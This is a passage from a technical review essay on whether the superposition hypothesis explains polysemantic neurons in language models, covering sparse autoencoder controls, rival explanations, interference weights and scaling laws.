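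Another problem is that the latents a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents for the same layer of GPT-2 small, by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" with no counterpart among the 768. Other latents repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained, and made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed similar latents at the same time.

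Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of a large dictionary, treating them as activation vectors. The second autoencoder had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each original atom. It represented the atom for Einstein as a mixture of directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. These mixtures accounted for 55% of the variance in the original atoms. The earlier formula gives a ceiling of about 9% for new random directions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain much of this. Many atoms in the large dictionary are partly combinations of more general ones, much as "red circle" combined a colour and a shape. But 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and we can't infer that "scientist" and "Germany" are the network's own units just because they are simpler.

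### Sparse structure in the data

Even an autoencoder that gave the same latents every time might be describing the kinds of things that appear in the network's inputs. A critic gives the example of a network that summarises pictures with two variables, "tree" and "size". A bush is moderately tree-like and small, a house is large and not tree-like, and a fir is large and very tree-like. The network's activation vectors lie in a plane, but pictures tend to show one of a few familiar things, so the vectors form clusters. An autoencoder trained on them could have one latent for bushes, one for houses and one for firs, with only one active at a time. With more latents, it might have separate ones for checkerberry and honeyberry bushes.

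Each latent would be sparse and interpretable, and there would be more latents than dimensions. This would look like superposition, but the network would compute with only two variables, both of which can be active at once. The network might never treat "bush" as a unit. The critic argues that good variables for thinking about a complicated world are usually of this kind, because a few of them can describe many situations, as temperature and volume do for the states of a gas. The penalty on active latents pushes autoencoders away from such variables.

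A random network can't serve as a control for this, because "tree" and "size" are learned. Agreement across seeds wouldn't help either, since two autoencoders could find the same clusters.

The best reply is that a language model has many tasks and works on roughly one at a time. The variables for drawing a tree are unused while the model completes a line of code. The variables for all tasks may well outnumber the dimensions, but the model can reuse dimensions because it rarely needs all the variables at once. Variables that may be dense within a task are therefore sparse across tasks. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents might also learn fifty general variables for animals rather than a thousand latents for particular species, since every other task needs latents too.

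This reply seems right about large language models, but accepting it means giving up the idea that each sparse latent is one of the things in superposition. The superposition would instead be between groups of variables, and it would again be an open question how many variables there are and whether they outnumber the dimensions.

### What the failed controls discredit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a well-known embarrassment in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for how many of the many places scanned would match by chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar artefact using a version of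 BERT with random weights. Several of its main directions of variation correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe detected this better than chance.

Picking the best of 73,728 latents for a concept resembles searching a whole brain for a match. The salmon comparison fits probes less well, because the salmon could not see the photographs, while a random network receives the words of the review and passes on information about them. A probe that succeeds on new reviews detects real information that the network never learned to use, so correcting for chance matches will not remove this kind of false positive.

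The dead salmon study discredited a method of analysis, but neuroscience's claims about living brains still had to be tested properly. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues likewise stress that their results count against the scores rather than against autoencoders. They are right, because if a high score is about equally likely whether or not an autoencoder has found learned features, it provides almost no evidence either way. Shi and colleagues add that a score can be reliable and consistently rank one autoencoder above another without measuring how well either recovers features.

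But this reply also weakens the evidence for the hypothesis. If sparse autoencoders are faulty instruments, their readable latents and good reconstructions support superposition in language models less than they seemed to, and the case for it again depends on other arguments.

### A better control

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their baselines alongside any new autoencoder, with the same data and settings and several seeds, and reading the gap on each measure separately. Méloux and colleagues suggest using many randomised networks to work out what a method finds when nothing has been learned, but call passing this test "a very low bar". To bear on superposition, an experiment would need more:

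- The researchers should randomise the part that the score is about. For a claim about directions, this means the atoms, and for a claim about when latents activate, the readouts.
- They should report what each score gives for an autoencoder that does nothing, and say beforehand how large a gap would count.
- They should show that their method recovers known features in superposition, with realistic correlations and many rare features. Otherwise a failure to find features means little.
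- They should also test it on a trained network that they know has no superposition, but whose inputs still form sparse, meaningful clusters.

None of the experiments above includes the last of these. A network that actually computed with two variables, "tree" and "size", would meet this need if its layer had room for both at right angles. The autoencoder should have as many latents, relative to the layer's width, as it would for a language model. If it still learned many readable latents for bushes, houses and firs, readable latents would not be evidence of superposition. If it found only the two variables and left the remaining latents unused, the latents found in language models would be much better evidence of superposition than they are now.

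## Other explanations of neurons that respond to unrelated things

If readable latents are weak evidence for superposition, the case for it depends more on the observation that first suggested it, that many neurons respond to unrelated things. This observation is well supported. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024) mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Neuroscientists find similar cells in brains and call the phenomenon mixed selectivity, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes.

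Chan wrote the post because many researchers and grantmakers treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity people observe. According to the hypothesis, features correspond to directions, and there are more features than dimensions. Under each rival explanation, at least one of these claims is false.

| Explanation | What the layer contains | What would separate it from superposition | Done in a trained language model? |
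|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated features | No more features than neurons, at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons | A rotation that gives every feature its own axis | Only in part |
| Accidental sharing | No more features than neurons, with some neurons shared and others idle | A count of features, or further training after splitting a shared neuron | Apparently not |
| Nonlinear representation | Properties that do not correspond to directions | Scaling the activations to see whether their meaning changes | Only in an image classifier |
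| Code without separate features | Arbitrary patterns, each standing for a whole item | Adding the patterns for two items to see whether both stay readable | Apparently not |

### Features at an angle to the neurons

The earlier example of two polysemantic neurons without superposition is easier to check with numbers. Suppose the neurons are A and B, and the two feature directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are the neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees. The readouts are dot products, as in the pentagon example.

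| Active features | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons respond to both features, but each feature can still be read without interference from the other. Rotating the activations back by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis again. The same is possible with a thousand features and a thousand neurons.

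In the residual stream, this would be expected even without superposition, because nothing in the network's design distinguishes the axes from other directions. Neurons are different because a function such as the ReLU acts on each one separately. This is also a problem for the rotation explanation, because feature 2 requires neuron B to output −0.71 and a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. If the neurons are at zero when no feature is active, features can only raise them. Two features that raise the same neuron then have directions with a positive dot product, so features at right angles can never share a neuron. Rotated features are possible in a ReLU layer only if some neurons are above zero when no feature is active, so that a feature can lower them.

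One of Chan's three reasons why training might still mix a small number of features across neurons is that it often stops at a solution that is good but not the best. Sparsity makes this more likely, because the inputs on which mixing does harm are rare. Chan considers this explanation one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. A second reason is that strongly correlated features may share a neuron, and data contain many correlations that people don't notice. The second reason is less convincing for the clearest cases in language models, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

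The remaining reason is that a computation may require mixing. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity

4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)²

with neurons that respond to x + y or to x − y, which are x and y turned by 45 degrees. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron responds to both. Training gave similar results from different starting weights, so the mixing was no accident. Chan accepts that one could call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neurons are not polysemantic and the researcher simply started with the wrong list.

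### Features that share a neuron by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a network similar to Elhage and colleagues' toy model, except that each input contains only one feature and training penalises the total size of the activations in the middle layer.

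Each feature starts with a small random weight on every neuron. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all weights down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start.

Sometimes two features, say dogs and aeroplanes, start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes, and the ReLU at the output removes the false signal. The network then makes no errors on its training data, so training doesn't separate the two features.

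With n features and m neurons, the chance that a given pair starts out on the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of those that collide have opposite signs, so the expected number of lasting pairs is about n²/4m. Experiments with the toy network agreed with this formula fairly well. For 1,000 features it gives:

| Neurons | Expected pairs sharing a neuron |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 |
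| 10,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 |

If a network has 1,000 features, a layer of 1,000 neurons has room for all of them, so superposition would no longer be necessary. Accidental sharing becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. Widening the layer while keeping the number of features fixed should therefore remove polysemanticity caused by superposition much faster than polysemanticity caused by accidental sharing.

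The toy network differs from language models in important ways. Its designers concede that the penalty on activations is uncommon in practice, although the published version finds that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. A reader objected that the features never occur together in training, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data either, but that the prediction was worth testing. Chan's informal experiments give the reply some support. Small networks were trained to compute the AND of pairs of inputs, a task that requires inputs to be active together. They did not learn one feature per neuron, even when they were wide enough to make no errors.

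A more serious difficulty is that the toy network has no ReLU in its middle layer, so its neurons can be negative. The neurons in a language model can hardly go below zero, so they can't use one sign for dogs and the other for aeroplanes, and would need some other way to represent both. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, imagine neurons that each respond to something in Python code and something in romance novels. The two kinds of text don't appear together, and the rest of the network already has information about which kind it is processing, so it could tell which of the two things a neuron is responding to.

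Accidental sharing is also hard to tell apart from superposition by looking only at the shared neuron. The dogs-and-aeroplanes neuron stores its features as h = f₁ − f₂, the same way that two superposed features were stored in one dimension in the earlier example. But in accidental sharing, other neurons in the layer are unused, and the layer has no more features than neurons.

Retraining the network from new starting weights would only partly help to distinguish accidental sharing from a shortage of neurons. Accidental pairings of features should change, but a crowded network could also pair its features differently each time. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a remedy for shared neurons that would be more useful as a test. One copies a shared neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training. The copies might then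 specialise, one in dogs and the other in aeroplanes. With the extra neuron, the network's errors should fall if it was short of neurons, but hardly change if the sharing was a harmless accident. The paper leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is accidental, and nobody seems to have answered this since.

### Representations without feature directions

Features might not be directions. If they are, doubling an activation vector doubles the value of every feature without adding new ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports an experiment that scaled the activations in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. According to Chan, this could change the network's classification from "cougar" to "fire screen", or from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag".

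This is awkward for the simplest linear picture, but it doesn't refute it. Later layers add constants and apply ReLUs, so doubling every feature can push some of them over a threshold and change the answer, even if each one is a direction. The result may also not carry over to language models, most of which rescale their activations before each layer. Chan would be surprised if networks used no nonlinear representations, but finds it plausible that most of their behaviour can be explained without them. (Features arranged in circles are a separate case, discussed later.)

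One could instead compare linear readouts with more powerful ones, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that a powerful readout may compute a property that the network does not represent. In the extreme case, GPT-3 used as the readout could recover almost anything from the raw words.

A network might also memorise items as arbitrary patterns. For example, three neurons that are each on or off can identify eight people, with codes from 000 to 111. Each neuron is on for four people who have nothing in common, so all three look polysemantic, but none has a useful interpretation on its own. Chan points out that theorists use codes like this to prove how much a network can store. Their constructions often need weights too large or too small for training to produce, but a network could conceivably learn something similar when it has to memorise a lot of evenly distributed data.

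Counting recoverable features would not distinguish such a code from superposition. A ReLU readout can pick out each person. For example, A − B + C − 1 is positive only for the person with code 101. Excluding 000, whose vector is zero, the code has seven recoverable features in three dimensions, so it passes the recovery-based test. A better test is to add the patterns for two people. Here 100 plus 001 gives 101, the code for a third person. In a wide layer with sparse features in superposition, both features would normally remain readable from the sum.

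### Things that are related after all

Some neurons may appear to respond to unrelated things only because the researcher doesn't know what those things have in common. A commenter on Chan's post imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system warms up and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

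Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may be responding to a shared word. For example, a neuron that is active for both a savings bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank". For 407 ambiguous words, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were between sentences that shared the word but not its meaning, and between sentences that shared the meaning but not the word. In all nine language models they tested, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

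Measures that count every such overlap as superposition therefore overestimate it. But correcting for the effect changed the classification of only 6.5% of the polysemantic neurons in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call their correction conservative, but even if the true figures were several times higher, the effect would not explain most polysemantic neurons. Treating words as features also makes the shortage of neurons worse, since GPT-2's vocabulary has far more tokens than each layer has neurons (3,072).

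Their most striking example fits their explanation poorly. One sparse autoencoder latent responded about equally to different meanings of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes a word's form. But the activity of a latent that responds to so many different words can't show which word is present, so the latent probably tracks something much more general.

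Other measures of polysemanticity are even looser. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. The groups for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 30%, and any neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be in both groups.

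### Three neurons for "social security"

The best-known attempt to find superposition in the neurons of a language model is by Gurnee and colleagues, who studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, linear readouts limited to a few neurons, to look for more than 100 features, including 21 compound words such as "social security", "blood pressure" and "prime factors". A language model usually receives the parts of a compound word as separate tokens and has to combine them to represent the new meaning. There are too many possible phrases for a layer to have a separate neuron for each.

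For each compound word, such as "social security", the researchers collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it. They added 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" would do badly at distinguishing the compound word from the other endings. Many single neurons distinguished it almost perfectly, but on a much larger collection of text the same neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

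Combining neurons solved the problem. As described earlier, the summed activations of three neurons picked out the compound word "social security" almost perfectly. Neel Nanda, who supervised the paper, later called it some of the first evidence that superposition actually happens in language models. His assessment appears in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the forum post that announced the paper.

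The result counts against several alternatives. It shows that the neurons were not just responding to one of the two words. It also doesn't fit the accidental sharing in Lecomte and colleagues' toy network, where each feature ends up on a single neuron and the others don't contribute. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons mattered, by comparing the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions after mixing all the neurons at random. The neurons were better at detecting compound words. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, the neurons should have had no advantage.

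That control excludes a rotation of the whole layer, but not one within small groups of neurons. Suppose the neurons come in groups of four, and each group represents four features as directions at right angles, each spread across the group's neurons. Every neuron would be polysemantic, adding and subtracting a few neurons would isolate each feature, and neurons would still outperform random mixtures of the entire layer, all without superposition. This arrangement is less likely because the neurons would need resting levels above zero, and because the variety of phrases each neuron responds to is hard to explain with so few features. Only counting the features can settle the matter, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but they did not attempt it.

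Twenty-one compound words are very few compared with the 8,192 neurons in each layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. To show that features outnumber neurons, the paper relies mainly on the many rare phrases and facts in text. This includes the familiar argument about how many people a model has learned about, which is open to Smith's objection.

They also looked for a sign of superposition in the weights. Their idealised model of phrase detection predicts neurons with large incoming weights and strongly negative constants, and they found these mainly in the first quarter of the layers. But a neuron that detects only one phrase would also need a negative constant, to keep it off when only one of the words is present. The pattern is therefore better evidence that early layers detect phrases than that they use superposition to do it.

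The seven models also provide a rough test of width, since they range from 2,048 to 16,384 neurons per layer. If the number of features stayed the same, features should share neurons less often in the wider models, whether the cause of sharing is a shortage of neurons or accidents of training. Yet Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how little the results for compound words changed with size. This is probably because larger models also learn more features, and so need more neurons. Networks trained on Othello or chess would allow a cleaner comparison, because the board stays the same size when the layers get wider.

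## Interference as a prediction about activations, weights and loss

Superposition should leave traces even if nobody can count the features. The main one is interference. Without altering anything inside the network, researchers can look for it in the activations, the weights and the way the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions, which training minimises) changes with the network's size. It is difficult to find a trace that a network without superposition would lack.

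### How large the interference should be

Shi and colleagues split a linear readout into three parts. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of feature directions plus a remainder r that no feature accounts for. The readout of feature i is the dot product of the activation vector h with some vector v:

v·h = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + (sum over all other features j of (v·wⱼ)fⱼ) + v·r

The term containing fᵢ is the signal, the sum is the crosstalk (interference), and v·r is the residual. If the list of features is imperfect, some crosstalk ends up in the residual, so a wrong reading alone does not show whether crosstalk or the residual caused it.

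Geometry sets a minimum for the overlaps that cause crosstalk. If n feature directions of length 1 share m dimensions, with n larger than m, their squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, counting each pair twice. The proof is short:

1. Write the dot products of all the directions with each other in an n-by-n grid. The diagonal holds n ones, and the other entries are the overlaps.
2. This matrix has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to n, the sum of the diagonal.
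3. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when m eigenvalues each equal n/m, which gives n²/m.
4. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves n²/m − n, or n(n − m)/m.

The pentagon reaches this minimum, since its squared overlaps add up to 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The minimum implies that the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the square of the Welch bound, which is close to 1/m when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For random directions, the average is exactly 1/m. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, even the best arrangement has an average squared overlap only about 4% lower than a random one.

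Suppose that 50 features are active at strength 1 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and that the feature directions are random. Each active feature shifts the readout of an inactive feature up or down by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. These shifts partly cancel, so the typical total crosstalk is about √(50/4,096), or 0.11. An active feature has a reading near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates active from inactive features well. The table shows the results for other numbers of active features in a layer that holds 100,000 features in all.

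| Active features | Typical crosstalk | Inactive features above 0.5, per input |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 1,200 |

Errors should therefore rise very steeply once inputs contain more than a certain number of features, and they should also depend on which features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a readout with a small negative constant and a ReLU can identify the active features in almost all combinations of up to roughly m/log n features, if the directions are suitably spread out. It can do so for every combination only up to about √m features, even with ideally spaced directions. Ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 356 and 64 features in the example. Between them, the readout should work for most combinations and fail for a few.

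### Overlap that any dictionary must have

Overlap between the atoms of a sparse autoencoder is not evidence of superposition, because the minimum above applies to any set of directions that outnumbers the dimensions. For the Llama 3.1 8B autoencoder described earlier, the researchers chose to use 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap had to be at least 0.015. This would be true even if the layer held only ten features, or if they had trained the autoencoder on noise.

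Measuring crosstalk with the atoms has the same flaw. If a researcher describes an activation vector as a sum of atoms and takes its dot product with another atom that overlaps them, the arithmetic guarantees some crosstalk. This crosstalk matters only if the network's later layers read the features in a similar way and have to handle the false signals. More useful evidence therefore comes from the network's mistakes, learned thresholds and weights, and from which features it places together. The table lists these consequences and rival explanations for them.

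| Consequence of overlap | Rival explanation | A more discriminating version |
|---|---|---|
| The network makes mistakes when certain features are active together. | The combination was rare in training, so the network never learned to handle it. | Overlaps measured on other inputs predict which absent feature the network will wrongly detect. |
| Negative constants keep neurons off when their input is small. | A neuron that detects a rare phrase needs a high threshold anyway. | With the same features, thresholds fall as layers get wider. |
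| Features that rarely occur together share a direction, often with opposite signs. | They are two ends of one variable, such as hot and cold, or share a neuron by accident. | The features are unrelated, and they separate as soon as the layer has room for all of them. |
| Large weights connect unrelated features. | Training never removed some of the random starting weights. | The weights make predictions worse, and training removes them when the layer has more dimensions. |

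Toy models show most of these consequences, as expected. Training produced small negative constants in the toy models that Ivanitskiy and colleagues review. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. Overlaps between the groups varied more than overlaps within them, and some were strongly negative. In language models, researchers have made the most progress on the prediction about weights.

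### Weights that connect unrelated features

Suppose one part of a transformer adds feature i to the residual stream along a direction w, and a later part reads feature j along a direction v. The dot product v·w is then the effective weight from feature i to feature j, which researchers call a virtual weight. If thousands of features pass through a few hundred dimensions, the network cannot set all these products independently. Some features will therefore have connections that serve no purpose, which Olah, Turner and Conerly call interference weights.

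Interference can be defined in two ways. One is to compare each virtual weight with the weight it would have in an ideal, larger network whose features did not share dimensions. The other is by the effect on loss: a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Olah and colleagues' main toy network had to reproduce 100 features, each active 2% of the time, after compressing them into 20 dimensions. Only the weight from each feature to itself is useful for this task. When they trained the network twice from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the other weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They point out that Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing the weights from features to output tokens in two small language models.

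The resemblance is suggestive but does little to distinguish between interference and leftovers from the random starting weights, which would also differ between seeds. Olah and colleagues obtained the closest match by stopping training early, when more of these leftovers would remain. After full training, the interference weights were more structured but still differed between runs. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

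The 2026 follow-up *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) found an interference weight in a trained one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. On the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Its effect on the output is only about a thousandth of that of the most important weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

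This is better evidence than the comparison of seeds because the features are tokens, which nobody had to discover with an autoencoder, and because the weight does measurable harm. If training could have set every virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason for this one to be large. But the example doesn't rule out a more ordinary kind of compression. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights compressed through 256 dimensions will contain unwanted entries whatever the method, even one like principal component analysis that doesn't rely on sparsity. The example shows that crowding in the residual stream does harm, but crowding was certain in a model with sixteen times as many tokens as dimensions.

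To extend the analysis beyond tokens, the researchers trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations. With 4,096 latents, it turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10%. Useful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a size cut-off could not separate them.

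Expanding a network's parameters a hundredfold creates a great deal of redundancy, whether or not its features are in superposition, so the 70% shouldn't be read as the share of the model that consists of interference. The 15% of weights left after the heavier pruning still number about 50 million, 17 times the original number of parameters. Harmful weights to or from the latents could also result from errors in the transcoder. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would leave fewer weights to explain.

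### Overlap that helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that interference, which the predictions so far treat as harmful, can help when features are correlated. Suppose that two features always occur together at the same strength f, and that a layer stores both along a single dimension, each with weight 0.71. The activation is 1.41f, and each readout is 0.71 × 1.41f = f, which is the correct value. Half of each readout is signal and half is crosstalk from the other feature. If only one feature occurs, at strength 1, both readouts are 0.5, when they should be 1 and 0.

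The same thing happens on a larger scale in a purely linear network whose features vary in no more than m independent ways. The crosstalk on feature i then equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, where |wᵢ| is the length of its direction, and this is the part of the feature's value missing from the signal. This arrangement also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of all the directions add up to m, compared with roughly n if each feature has a direction of full length and a ReLU filters out the crosstalk. Weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero, therefore favours helpful overlap, and so does a narrow layer.

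The paper tested this on real word statistics. A toy network received a list showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, compressed the list through a narrow layer and was trained to reproduce it. The word "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 in ordinary passages but near zero when each word appeared alone, because it relied on the surrounding words. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", a negative constant and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

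Both mechanisms were common in a version of the network with 800 dimensions. At a recovery threshold of 0.5, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 required a nonlinear readout. That is about 5.7 recoverable words per dimension, though the threshold is lenient.

Someone who expected harmful interference but found helpful interference could attribute this to correlations between features and keep the superposition hypothesis. But the revised theory also makes new predictions. The sign of the overlap between two features should follow from how often they occur together, which researchers can measure in advance. A feature should be easier to recover in its usual context than alone. Related features should form tighter clusters in narrower layers and under stronger weight decay. In the toy network, clusters of related words were distinct with 200 dimensions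 and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay to the 800-dimension version made them distinct again.

These new predictions are weak tests of superposition because most of them also hold for principal component analysis, which places related words together and uses one to help reconstruct another. Researchers had found such clusters in word vectors long before anyone applied the idea of superposition to language models. Helpful overlap therefore can't distinguish a layer with many correlated features from one with fewer underlying variables. The handling of "Beatles" is more distinctive because it combines helpful overlap with a threshold, which principal component analysis lacks.

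Underlying variables can also create patterns when features are not correlated. In another experiment from the same paper, a network learned to give the direction from one American city to another, for 1,000 cities. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so their co-occurrence could not have shaped the result. Yet the cities' vectors formed a map of the United States when projected onto two directions, because the network had learned each city's coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only those two directions were kept, and to 22% when only those two were removed. Someone who treated each city as a feature would count a thousand overlapping directions where the network mainly used two variables. The paper proposes checking whether a pattern matches how often the features occur together. If it doesn't, the pattern probably reflects a variable that the network computes with.

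### Loss and the width of the network

Interference may also explain how language models improve with size. The part of the loss that depends on size falls roughly as a power of size, which is called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives the power from geometry. If interference causes most of the loss, and the loss grows with the square of the overlaps, then the loss should be proportional to the average squared overlap. That average is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling m should halve this part of the loss.

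They tested the argument on a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. With enough weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. When they reversed the weight decay, so that training pushed every feature direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features, and their directions overlapped.

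Without superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the ignored features, so how it changed with the width m depended on the feature frequencies. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α − 1). With strong superposition, the loss fell as 1/m^β, where β was 1.01, 1.0 or 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. The prediction that β is 1 fails only when frequencies drop steeply, with α above about 1.5. β then rises towards 2(α − 1), because the rare features, which the network squeezes together, come to account for most of the loss.

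Liu and colleagues then studied four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and fitted a common exponent to the losses on four collections of text. The fit had 18 adjustable numbers, including a minimum loss for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, and gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for Chinchilla, another family of models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near 1, but about two error margins below it.

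This is a riskier prediction than most in the field, because the geometry fixes the exponent before anyone measures a language model. It also distinguishes the toy model's two regimes. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so a network without superposition should have an exponent near 0, far from 0.91. But this assumes that tokens are the right features. If the loss depends mainly on other features, and their frequencies have an α of about 1.9, a network without superposition would also have an exponent of about 0.9.

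The evidence that the language models are in the strong-superposition regime relies on overlap that non-zero vectors must have when they outnumber the dimensions. Liu and colleagues looked only at the output layer, which holds a vector for every token and uses it to score that token as the next one. They inferred strong superposition because all these vectors have non-zero lengths and there are far more tokens than dimensions. The same would be true of an output layer with random weights. They also found that the average squared overlap between the vectors was roughly 1/m, as it would be for random vectors. This shows that the vectors are not bunched together with much larger overlaps, but it does not show that training arranged them to reduce interference.

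Shi and colleagues make the related criticism that the analysis leaves out the middle layers and cannot identify what causes the loss to fall across the whole network. Width is also hard to separate from depth, because developers usually increase both together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate when the two are balanced. If so, an exponent near 1 would partly reflect how developers choose the width and depth of their models.

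Other theories predict the same exponent. In one, many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, and averaging m such errors reduces their variance to 1/m without superposition. Another gives 1/m for networks that grow while the amount of training data stays fixed. Liu and colleagues reply that both apply to networks with more capacity than their task requires, whereas language models have too little. That objection is reasonable, but the exponent can't show which theory fits the circumstances. Theories in which networks fit smooth functions or learn skills in order of frequency are weaker alternatives. Their exponents depend on the data, so they could accommodate 0.91 but would not have predicted it.

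A stronger test would vary the width while keeping depth and data fixed, and check whether the interference measured in each network predicts its loss. Shi and colleagues propose testing interference this way, by changing either the width or the statistics of the features. Varying weight decay instead would give results that are difficult to interpret without knowing how the features are correlated. Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition, but their toy features are independent of each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that weight decay encourages helpful overlap when features are correlated.

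### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues also predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than ordinary networks. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the model doesn't compute the rest. An ordinary network computes every neuron on every input, so computing a neuron reserved for a rare feature is nearly always wasteful. If only the active neurons required computation, a network could give each rare feature its own neuron without any extra computation.

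Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, but Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, had tested it on toy models. They compared an ordinary network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. They estimated the number of features per dimension from the lengths of the feature directions. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension, and the figure fell towards one as the number of experts increased.

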